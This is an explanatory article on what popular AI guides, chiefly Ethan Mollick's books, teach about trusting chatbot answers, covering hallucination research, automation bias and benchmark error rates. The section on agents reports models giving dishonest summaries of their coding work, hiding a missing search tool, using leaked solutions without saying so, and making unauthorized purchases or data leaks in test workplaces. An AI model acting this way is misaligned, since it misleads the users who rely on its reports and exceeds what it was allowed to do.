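# What popular AI usage guides teach people about trusting model outputs

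## What is the right amount of trust in a chatbot's answer?

Popular AI usage guides are the books, courses, company help pages and on-screen notices that teach people how to use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of their advice is about trust, meaning how far to believe an answer, when to check it, and what work to hand over. A book may spend a chapter on a point that a notice under the chat window covers in one line. The term excludes research papers and technical manuals for programmers, although researchers supply most of the evidence on whether the advice is any good.

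Readers may ignore a guide's advice even when it is correct, and those who follow it may not make better decisions. Judging a guide therefore requires evidence on whether its advice is accurate, whether readers follow it, and whether their decisions improve. Few researchers have tested a specific guide, so much of the relevant evidence comes from experiments on similar instruction or on users in general.

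### Why a false answer reads like a true one

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which may be parts of words.) The program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers first fit the model to an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in that writing is labeled true or false. The model learns the patterns in it. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, and models rarely get them wrong. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but a sentence that begins "She was born on" still needs a date, and the model can supply a false one in a sentence as well formed as a true one. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or invented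 statement that a model presents as fact.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved, for a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

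Later stages of training remove many of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this by rewarding guesses. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. When they asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?", all three gave specific, wrong expansions, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". The Production Guild of Great Britain uses the initials. Error rates in current systems depend heavily on the task. Polish is a poor guide to which answers are wrong, but people still rely on it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found with older models that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the added length did not make it more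 accurate.

### Trust and reliance

Long before chatbots, researchers developed the vocabulary for this problem by studying autopilots and industrial control rooms. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means relying on a machine too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly and make skewed decisions. Disuse means neglecting a machine that would have helped, commonly because it has given too many false alarms. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the people who have to operate the system.

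Both misuse and disuse have caused serious problems in practice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. It also cites paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, undermining their benefits.

Their review also distinguished trust from reliance, and most later work depends on that distinction. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the act of using what the machine provides. Beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance, but other factors can intervene. An operator may trust an automatic system but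 have no time to switch it on, and a student with an hour to go before a deadline may paste in an answer she only half believes.

Asking people how much they trust AI cannot establish whether they use it well. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who made decisions with AI advice. They concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Someone may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

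Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability, which leads to misuse, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it, which leads to disuse. Matching trust to a chatbot's average accuracy doesn't settle whether to accept a particular answer. Someone who asks about a drug dose has to accept or reject the answer they get, and they can't tell whether it is correct from knowing that the chatbot is right 90% of the time.

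### Four outcomes, and a user who accepts 91 answers in 100

A user judges well by accepting a chatbot's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also count inappropriately delegating a decision to the system as overreliance. They stress that people seldom overrely on purpose. One of their examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had made up.

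Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 90 are right. The numbers below are invented to show how a user might handle the answers.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 85 | 5 (underreliance) | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 6 (overreliance) | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The user in the table accepts 91% of the answers from a system that is 90% accurate, so their acceptance rate nearly matches its accuracy. But they also accept six of the ten wrong answers. Someone who accepted 90 of the 100 answers at random would, on average, accept 81 right answers and nine wrong ones, while a perfect judge would accept only the 90 right ones. The acceptance rate is nearly the same for all three people, so it is almost useless as a measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. The user does better than chance but still misses most of the errors.

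*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about the confidence scores that researchers extract from models. The paper separates calibration, which is whether stated confidence matches how often the model is right, from discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for picking out the errors.

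This also limits how much a user can rely on the model to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In a simulation that Yona and colleagues built to resemble real confidence scores, the model started with a 25% error rate. Cutting that to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also required withholding 52% of the right answers.

Lee and See already considered calibration too coarse a standard on its own, so they added two more. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what the system can do. Specificity is whether the trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. A chatbot user whose trust is highly specific would believe an answer about the capital of Peru far more readily than one about the birthday of a minor official, though both come from the same program in the same tone. Calibrated trust is therefore most usefully defined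 as trust that matches the system's reliability on the task at hand.

How much to trust an answer depends on both its reliability and the harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues worked out a scoring rule for models that readers can also use. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, acting on it earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% when an error loses as much as a right answer gains, 75% when it loses three times as much, and 90% when it loses nine times as much. The threshold might be near the low end of this range for the meaning of an acronym and near the high end for an elevator's load limit.

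The rule also affects how we judge the user in the table. This comparison assumes they go without any answer they reject. If errors carry no penalty, the user scores 85 and a person who believes everything scores 90, so the user's scepticism lowers their score. If each error loses nine points, the user scores 31 and the believer scores zero. Their scores are equal when each error loses 1.25 points. "Be more sceptical" is thus bad advice for some tasks and good advice for others, even with the same chatbot and reader. A reader who looks up doubtful answers may recover some of the five right ones that the user in the table rejected, but checking takes time and may not be worth it when little is at stake.

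### Automation bias

People do not always weigh an answer this way before acting on it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning of it. With a chatbot, repeating an invented quotation would be a commission error, and overlooking a contract clause because the chatbot's summary left it out would be an omission error.

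One of Skitka's experiments is a real counterpart to the invented table. Eighty students worked through simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew the aid could fail and the other instruments were always accurate. The aid's directives were right 94% of the time, but the students estimated about 82%, so their stated trust was too low. Yet of the six times the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, they followed it 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

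Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid also missed more, 2.44 on average compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and watched the gauges themselves. But the group with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, about 89 compared with 84. People can rely too much on an aid and still do better with it overall, so someone who looks only at the total will not notice the errors the aid introduced.

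It is uncertain how far this carries over to chatbots. The students had to steer and monitor at once, and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found in their review of such experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that people become complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at leisure can, at least in principle, check it more easily. But Parasuraman and Manzey also found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, which suggests that neither is just a beginner's mistake.

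### Why conversation is harder to score

The table works because every answer in it is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it. Even then, reliance is harder to score than it looks, because a person who chooses the same option as the machine may have been going to choose it anyway. To tell the difference, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. Researchers can then look only at the cases where the first answer and the advice differed. They count how often people switched when the advice was right and they were wrong, and how often people kept their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. Ordinary chatbot users seldom write down an answer before they ask, so this comparison is usually impossible outside a laboratory.

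Open-ended text adds further difficulties, which Ibrahim and colleagues trace to how people use language models. A conversation runs over many turns, and a suggestion in the second may shape what the user asks in the tenth, with no single point at which the user accepted it. An answer can also be partly right, and a user may keep its outline, drop one of its claims and copy a false sentence. They also describe a user who finds the model's argument for one of two options convincing but picks the other, and it isn't obvious whether that user relied on the model. Questions about a career or a quarrel with a friend may have no correct answer to score against.

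Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring more than agreement. For written work, researchers could compare the model's text with the user's final version, sentence by sentence, to see how much the user kept. For long conversations, they could track the model's influence from turn to turn. They could also record whether people open the sources an answer cites. When a task has no answer key, they propose judging reliance by results. A person overrelied if they used the model and did not get the outcome they wanted, and underrelied if they failed without it but would have succeeded with it. This definition extends to almost any task, but luck can affect the result, because a sensible plan can fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot and a reckless one can succeed.

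Planting errors avoids some of these problems. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted plausible falsehoods into a chatbot's replies while 77 people solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip. They then looked for those falsehoods in the finished work. Because the researchers knew which statements were false, they could score free text almost as cleanly as a yes-or-no choice. However, the method required tasks with clear, measurable results, and the researchers told participants to use the model, while people at home can choose not to. Earlier experiments on language models mostly asked for true-or-false judgments of single statements. Most of the evidence on overreliance therefore concerns questions that someone could look up, and there is much less on personal advice.

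## How often are chatbots wrong in 2026?

Since late 2025, companies, researchers and journalists have published chatbot error rates ranging from under 1% to more than 50%. The lowest is the share of one ChatGPT model's claims that were false, and the highest is the share of financial questions that major models failed to answer correctly. Both can be accurate because the testers used different questions and models and counted different things as errors. Judging a guide's advice therefore requires the error rate for a particular kind of task.

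### Facts from memory

The simplest test is to switch off web search and ask a model for facts. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does this with hard questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), measures both what a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining doesn't lower it, and a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones.

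When the AA-Omniscience test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. By spring 2026 the top score was 33, and in early September the company ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 44. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the autumn 2026 version, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, although the company had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

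Models with similar net scores can have very different shares of right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers is the share of right answers minus the net score. The model declined or only partly answered the remaining questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026, older questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
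| Gemini 4 Carbon (autumn 2026) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than any other model. It also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, which declined to answer far more often. Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice for a trivia game with no penalty for errors. Under Kalai and colleagues' proposed scoring rule, Gemini 4 Carbon is better if a wrong answer loses more than about half the points a right answer earns.

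These figures are easy to confuse with the "hallucination rate" on the same leaderboard. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not right, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. The rate works out to about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1, though only 22% of its responses were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%.

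A low rate doesn't make a model useful either. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. In the autumn, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. It missed the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

### Why models still guess

OpenAI argued in September 2025 that models guess because training and grading reward guessing. Some graders have since changed their rules. Besides the penalty in AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis now runs a test of legal work, built with the company Harvey. In that test, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

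But AA-Omniscience's penalty of one point per error is mild. A model still gets its highest expected net score by guessing whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, according to the formula from Kalai and colleagues.

A newer model can guess more often than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes how the company tested the model, also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the test had counted only right answers, Mythos 5.1 would have scored higher than Mythos 5.

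### What search changes

A model with web search can look up a fact instead of guessing, but it can still pick a poor page or misreport a good one. Google DeepMind's FACTS tests score search and memory separately. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search questions and 35% fewer on questions answered from memory.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that no model reached 70% accuracy overall. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on the part that tests whether an answer sticks to a document the user has supplied, and about 46% on questions about images. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the 69.0% score shows that supplying the right text does not guarantee a faithful answer.

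Most developers' tests use difficult prompts, so they are weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use. An exception is OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the 2025 release of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, got 4.5% of claims wrong and made at least one major error in 4.8% of responses. The figures for the older GPT-4o were 12.9% and 20.6%.

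A system looks more reliable when its errors are counted per claim rather than per response. According to OpenAI figures reported by Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong on prompts that imitate real conversations, but 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. If errors occur independently at the 0.8% rate, an answer with seven claims has about a 5% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a report with 50 claims has about a 33% chance. A long briefing is therefore more likely to contain an error than a short reply from the same model.

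### One model, several error rates

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 Thinking vary with the test. Its release chart shows major errors in 4.8% of responses, while the later comparison that Aigazine describes shows 7.3%. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that cites OpenAI's documentation via the news site Mashable, reports a 16.8% hallucination rate for the same model. That figure apparently applies without browsing, since the post says GPT-5.2's rate drops when browsing is on.

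Free and paid users also get different models. In August 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5.6 Luna for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares both with the previous model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on three sets of difficult prompts. One set resembles ordinary conversations that depend heavily on facts, another consists of conversations in which users had flagged an error, and the last covers medical, legal and financial questions. A separate AI model with web access graded the answers.

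Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on all three sets. Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% fewer on the others. Free and paying users who follow the same guide may therefore need different amounts of caution.

These cuts are relative, so a 60% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 40% to 16%. OpenAI warns that even the absolute rates on these prompts don't reflect average use, because it chose prompts on which models were likely to fail. Hallucinations are still clearly becoming less common. AInauten's *OpenAI claims ChatGPT’s new default model hallucinates way less* cites OpenAI figures showing that GPT-5.5 Instant had already produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. If the two sets of high-stakes prompts were comparable, the two updates together removed about 80% of such errors.

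The effort setting, which controls how much time a model spends reasoning before it answers, matters too. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest settings because these account for the vast majority of use. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported that the scores in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra are the model's best at any setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the model's system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

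Outside testers can also get a different result from the developer. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a net score of 57 on AA-Omniscience. In early September, Artificial Analysis gave a score of 43 to Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model. Anthropic used only the public questions, and Fable 5.1 passes requests that trigger its safeguards to another model. Either difference may have contributed to the gap.

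### News, health and money

Outside audits usually find more errors than companies' own tests do. Auditors tend to use questions the public might ask, and human reviewers can count failures that a grader checking single facts would miss.

The most widely cited audit of AI assistants on news is an October 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. It found significant issues in 45% of responses, with sourcing problems in 31%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited these results in July, although the assistants tested are now more than a year old. The 45% is not the share of false answers, because a factually correct response can still have a sourcing problem.

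Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several models repeated misinformation when it asked them about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some of this happened after Full Fact had published its own articles on the claims, so publishing a correction online did not ensure that a chatbot would use it.

The charity has also started a regular benchmark, and its first report is titled *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The audit followed five leading models for ten weeks and found persistent failures on civic facts that change over time, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. For questions like these, one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

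*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but handle context badly, in ways that can subtly make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate. Checking each fact in such an answer would not reveal the problem.

*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". Results can vary widely with the choice of questions. On OpenAI's HealthBench, which grades health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.5 out of 100 on one variant, 58.3 on the main test and 36.6 on the variant made of hard cases (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Responses can lose points for omissions as well as errors, so a score of 36.6 does not mean that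 63% of the answers were false.

The subscription also matters here. On HealthBench Professional, a version of the benchmark for clinicians' use, OpenAI reported scores of 54.0 for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol and 44.1 for Luna.

Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. The headline describes these failures as wrong answers, but they could include refusals and incomplete answers, which are much less likely to cost someone money. Even so, neither this result nor the medical one supports telling people that they can take a chatbot's financial or medical advice without checking it.

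### Which warnings from 2023 still hold

Guides from 2023 often warned that chatbots invent references, fail at arithmetic and know nothing of recent events. No single number shows how much has changed since then. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on real examples that people had flagged as untrue and GPT-6 Astra on flagged conversations, but different models had produced the errors in each set, so the two results can't be compared directly. The closest to a direct comparison is OpenAI's 2025 chart, which shows a drop in errors from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking, but GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4.

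The warning about references still holds. *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time* (Mallett, 2025) reported on the problem in November 2025. The rate in that title shouldn't be applied to late-2026 models, especially with search on, but the cause remains. Models get rare facts wrong from memory, including details of papers that few people cite, and the form of a citation is easy to imitate.

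Search makes another kind of error more important, where the chatbot cites a real source that does not support its claim. Checking that a link opens will catch an invented source but not this error. The sourcing problems in the EBU and BBC study suggest that readers also need to read the cited passage.

The old advice about arithmetic is the most outdated. Current models solve problems far beyond school mathematics, and many can write and run a short program instead of predicting the digits of an answer. A calculation can still be wrong if the model misreads the user's spreadsheet. Anthropic tests for this kind of error, which it calls "input hallucination" and defines as misrepresenting a file or something the user said. It found significantly less of it in Mythos 5.1 than in earlier models.

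The first version of ChatGPT could not search the web, and its training text ended in 2021. Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026 with training data up to June 2026, and chatbots with search can find newer material. The general warning that "it knows nothing of recent events" is therefore out of date. Full Fact's results support a narrower warning that a chatbot may give an old answer as though it were current when asked about facts that change, such as who holds an office.

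### When an agent misreports its work

Guides from 2023 had little reason to discuss AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser, files or email. An agent can make factual errors like any chatbot, but it can also misreport what it did. For example, it may say it ran a test when it did not, and the user sees only the final message.

Some models have quickly become more honest about their work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's system card for those models, reports that Claude Fable 5 summarized its coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI ran a similar test on coding tasks it chose to provoke false reports. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed web search and the search tool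 was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

Agents can also do things the user never asked for. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. Default instructions about when to ask the user for approval cut Sol's rate to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. With those instructions, Astra still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of the cases that tested for them. OpenAI designed these situations to cause trouble, so the rates should be lower in ordinary office work.

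An agent can get a correct result without fully explaining how it did so. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, for instance in a newer release of the same software. In a small sample, the model used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The code might work, but a user who took it as evidence that the model could solve such problems unaided would trust it too much on the next problem.

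## What do popular books tell readers about relying on AI?

People who read a popular book about AI are more likely to come away with a mental model of what the system is and how it will behave than to ever look up a hallucination rate. That mental model can also guide how closely they check the system's work. Someone who thinks of it as an intern, for example, would probably check more closely than someone who thinks of it as a specialist.

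Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, has offered several such pictures. His *Co-Intelligence* (2024) was a New York Times bestseller and has appeared in more than 25 languages. Its successor, *Co-Existence*, came out on October 20, 2026 and debuted on the same list, according to *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026). Between the books he revised his advice in a newsletter, One Useful Thing, so readers can follow how his view of checking model outputs changed as the models improved. Topol adds that no AI company funds Mollick, although he gets early access to some models.

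### Four rules from 2024

In an interview with Stanford Seed (2024), a Stanford institute that works with entrepreneurs, Mollick explained the four rules of *Co-Intelligence*.

| Rule | Mollick's explanation | What it implies about checking |
|---|---|---|
| Always invite AI to the table | Nobody knows what AI is good or bad at in a given job, so people must find out by using it for everything they can | Readers learn from their own trials where it fails |
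| Be the human in the loop | AI is better than many people at parts of their jobs, but not at the whole job | A person keeps the work they do best |
| Treat AI like a human, and tell it what kind | Models learned from human language and respond best to it | Nothing directly, though it affects how answers come across |
| Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use | The technology is at an early stage | Readers should retry tasks that failed |

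Mollick's loose rule of thumb was that people need about ten hours with AI systems to get a feel for what they can do. This practice mostly teaches people about errors they can see. A user notices within seconds that a spreadsheet formula won't run, but someone who never looks up an invented court case will count it as a success. Ten hours of use without checking the answers could therefore increase people's trust in AI without helping them judge when it is reliable.

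In the interview, Mollick explained the second rule mostly as career advice, saying that people should work out what they do well, get better at it and give other parts of the job to the AI. The rule also sounds like an instruction to check everything, and he later described the book that way. A lawyer who follows the career advice by keeping the courtroom work and handing over the research may still file a brief that cites invented cases.

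Mollick told Stanford Seed that the 2024 models were "pretty accurate" and still better than most of the advice an entrepreneur would get. That is a sensible comparison for a founder who can't afford a lawyer, but an experiment he cited from Kenya shows its limits. Researchers gave entrepreneurs advice from GPT-4, and by his account the strongest entrepreneurs became 18% more profitable while the weakest did worse. A struggling shopkeeper could not have decided whether to take the advice just by knowing that it was good on average.

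The fourth rule has held up well as a forecast. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) counts 180 models that are now better than GPT-4 was at its release, including 19 that can run on a modern smartphone. The rule is less reliable for any particular weakness. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor. Readers who retry failed tasks on a new model should therefore also recheck tasks that earlier models handled well.

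### The trouble with treating it like a person

Mollick knew that his third rule, to treat AI like a person, carried risks. In a March 2024 passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, he says he is speaking metaphorically when he writes that an AI "thinks" or "understands". He kept the comparison because he believed people work with AI most easily if they picture "an alien person rather than a human-built machine". According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, he called this an "interesting trap" in a webinar. He said that treating AI like a person gets users 90% of the way there, but they also have to remember that it is software.

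That may be true of getting useful work out of a chatbot, but some of the habits people use to judge one another fail when they judge a chatbot's work. A person who talks fluently and at length about tax law usually knows some tax law. With a chatbot, length is a poor sign of accuracy, yet Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer. People also assume that someone who can do a hard task can do an easier one of the same kind, which is often not true of AI.

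The second half of the rule, telling the AI what kind of person to be, has a similar limit. Mollick told Stanford Seed that a model tends to answer from the middle of the range of possible answers, which makes its advice generic. Telling it that it is an expert marketing manager in India moves it to another part of the range. The reply should then be more specific, but that doesn't make it more accurate. It may be less accurate if the model adds local facts that appear rarely in its training text, since models get such facts wrong most often.

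*Co-Intelligence* also describes the system as a program that generates text, which leads to better checking. In passages excerpted in Lynch Insights' *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick explains that a model keeps only the numerical weights from its training, not the text it trained on. He warns that asking a chatbot about itself begins "a creative writing exercise". A reader who remembers this won't take a chatbot's account of how it reached an answer as evidence that the answer is right, while someone who pictures a colleague will naturally ask "Are you sure?" and feel reassured by a yes.

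Reviewers repeated both the book's idea of AI as a partner and its warning about reliability, with different emphasis. Rose, in *Learning to Live With AI*, summarizes the third rule as giving in to the impulse to think of AI as a person. Sanders, in *Better Together*, calls the book's AI a highly capable "but often unreliable intellectual partner". That description would serve most readers better than the rule, because they would learn from it to expect errors.

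### From intern to wizard

In One Useful Thing's *On Working with Wizards*, Mollick recalled that *Co-Intelligence* described people using AI as a sort of intern or co-worker and correcting its mistakes. By September 2025, he thought the newest systems had outgrown this arrangement. He now typed a vague request and got back finished work, with little idea of how the AI had produced it. He called this working with a wizard.

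He tested AI tools on material he knew well. Google's NotebookLM used his book and about 140 of his posts to make a video about what had happened in AI since the book. He went through the video several times, and every number was right. In less than ten minutes, GPT-5 Pro found a small error in an academic paper that had taken him over a year. The error involved two tables, and no reader had noticed it before. Claude turned a teaching spreadsheet about a desk manufacturer into one about a cheese shop. He would have made some choices differently, but he saw no factual errors in any of the results.

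Three tasks are too few to establish much about reliability. A system that made a factual error in half of all such tasks would still complete three without an error about one time in eight. Mollick also wrote that he had been asking GPT-5 Pro all sorts of other questions and hadn't found an error yet, but that this didn't mean there were none. OpenAI's chart shows major errors in 4.8% of responses from the related model GPT-5 Thinking. If GPT-5 Pro had the same rate and its errors were independent, someone who asked it 20 questions would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one response with a major error, and might never notice it.

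This experience led Mollick to advise people to "embrace provisional trust". He argued that perfect verification was becoming impossible because checking can take longer than doing the work, and some work is too sophisticated for the user to check at all. He said people should ask whether a result is useful enough for the purpose rather than whether it is completely correct.

This is close to the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, but that rule needs an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, and a wizard's client has little to base one on. Mollick argues that with enough practice, people come to sense which results are likely to be sound.

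He sees two difficulties with this himself. The first is that people may get no feedback when the AI is wrong. A driver whose GPS is wrong soon reaches a dead end, but a wrong figure in a research analysis may never be noticed, and the AI's errors get harder to find as it improves. The second is that people lose a chance to build their own judgment each time they hand over a task. He asks, without answering, how anyone can learn to verify work in a field they haven't mastered when AI keeps them from mastering it.

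The argument for provisional trust is weaker where it justifies accepting "good enough" on the grounds that perfect checking is impossible. Partial checks are often useful. An investor can't rebuild every formula in a financial model, but she can test the two or three assumptions that would change her decision. Mollick did more than this with the video, and he also went over the spreadsheet carefully. Readers would be safer copying what he did in the essay than remembering only its phrase about trust.

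In the wizards essay, Mollick wrote that he couldn't be sure what the AI had done, since the steps Claude listed were only summaries. One reader objected in the comments that this secrecy is a design choice. An agent works largely by calling tools, and a company can show those calls to the user or hide them. The reader watched Claude Code work and often caught it about to report success with a test still failing. A full record of commands and file changes partly solves Mollick's problem, though only for people who can read it. It is better evidence than the agent's closing message, which may misreport the work.

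Two months later, Mollick gave his second rule a new meaning. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that the "human in the loop" was changing from someone who fixes AI mistakes into someone who directs AI work. Using a chatbot always involved directing it, but the change matters because a director can approve a result without looking for mistakes.

### How Mollick checked his own work

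Mollick's role had shrunk further by June 2026, when he tested Claude Fable 5 before its release. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, published on One Useful Thing, he wrote that he was no longer sure he was even the wizard. He felt more like a patron who describes what he wants, pays for it and judges the result.

Mollick still found mistakes when he checked the model's work. He asked it for an interactive map of travel times from various cities, and it retrieved more than 2,200 flights along with rail schedules and road speeds. He noticed that the times for remote places such as Greenland were only estimates, and he had the model look up the real ones. He also had it build software for comparing human and AI judgments in research, a job that took nine and a half hours. His expertise let him spot some errors and omissions, some of which came from the design he had asked for. He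 spent only an hour with the software and expected a software engineer to find bugs he had missed. Someone without his expertise would have found fewer errors than he did.

In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick explained that he wrote *Co-Intelligence* when people used chatbots and added their own knowledge and scepticism as they went along. Companies had since built agents that outperform people in some important areas of work, so he wrote a new book about AI that is sometimes, but not always, better than its user. He was stricter with this book, drafting every chapter himself, having several AI models check his facts, and reading every paper he cited.

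In July, Mollick reported another check in One Useful Thing. He gave GPT-5.6 Sol the full PDF of the book after it had been professionally edited and proofread. The AI worked for 30 minutes, tracked down 195 references and returned pages of notes. Mollick wrote that every note was accurate and that he could spot no errors. If anything, he found the AI too nitpicky.

This is impressive, but it doesn't mean that the AI caught every mistake in the 195 references. Mollick was judging the notes it wrote, and it would have written no note for a mistake it missed. If ten references had been faulty and the AI had flagged seven, all seven notes would have been correct, but Mollick wouldn't have learned about the other three from them. Accurate notes protect an author against what Skitka calls commission errors, but not against omission errors.

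An author needs independent evidence to know what such a check misses. He could plant a few false references, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues planted falsehoods in chatbot replies, and see how many the AI finds. Or he could look up a random sample of the references it passed. If he checked 30 and found nothing wrong, he could be fairly confident that fewer than one in ten of the rest were faulty. Mollick did a far more thorough independent check by reading his sources himself.

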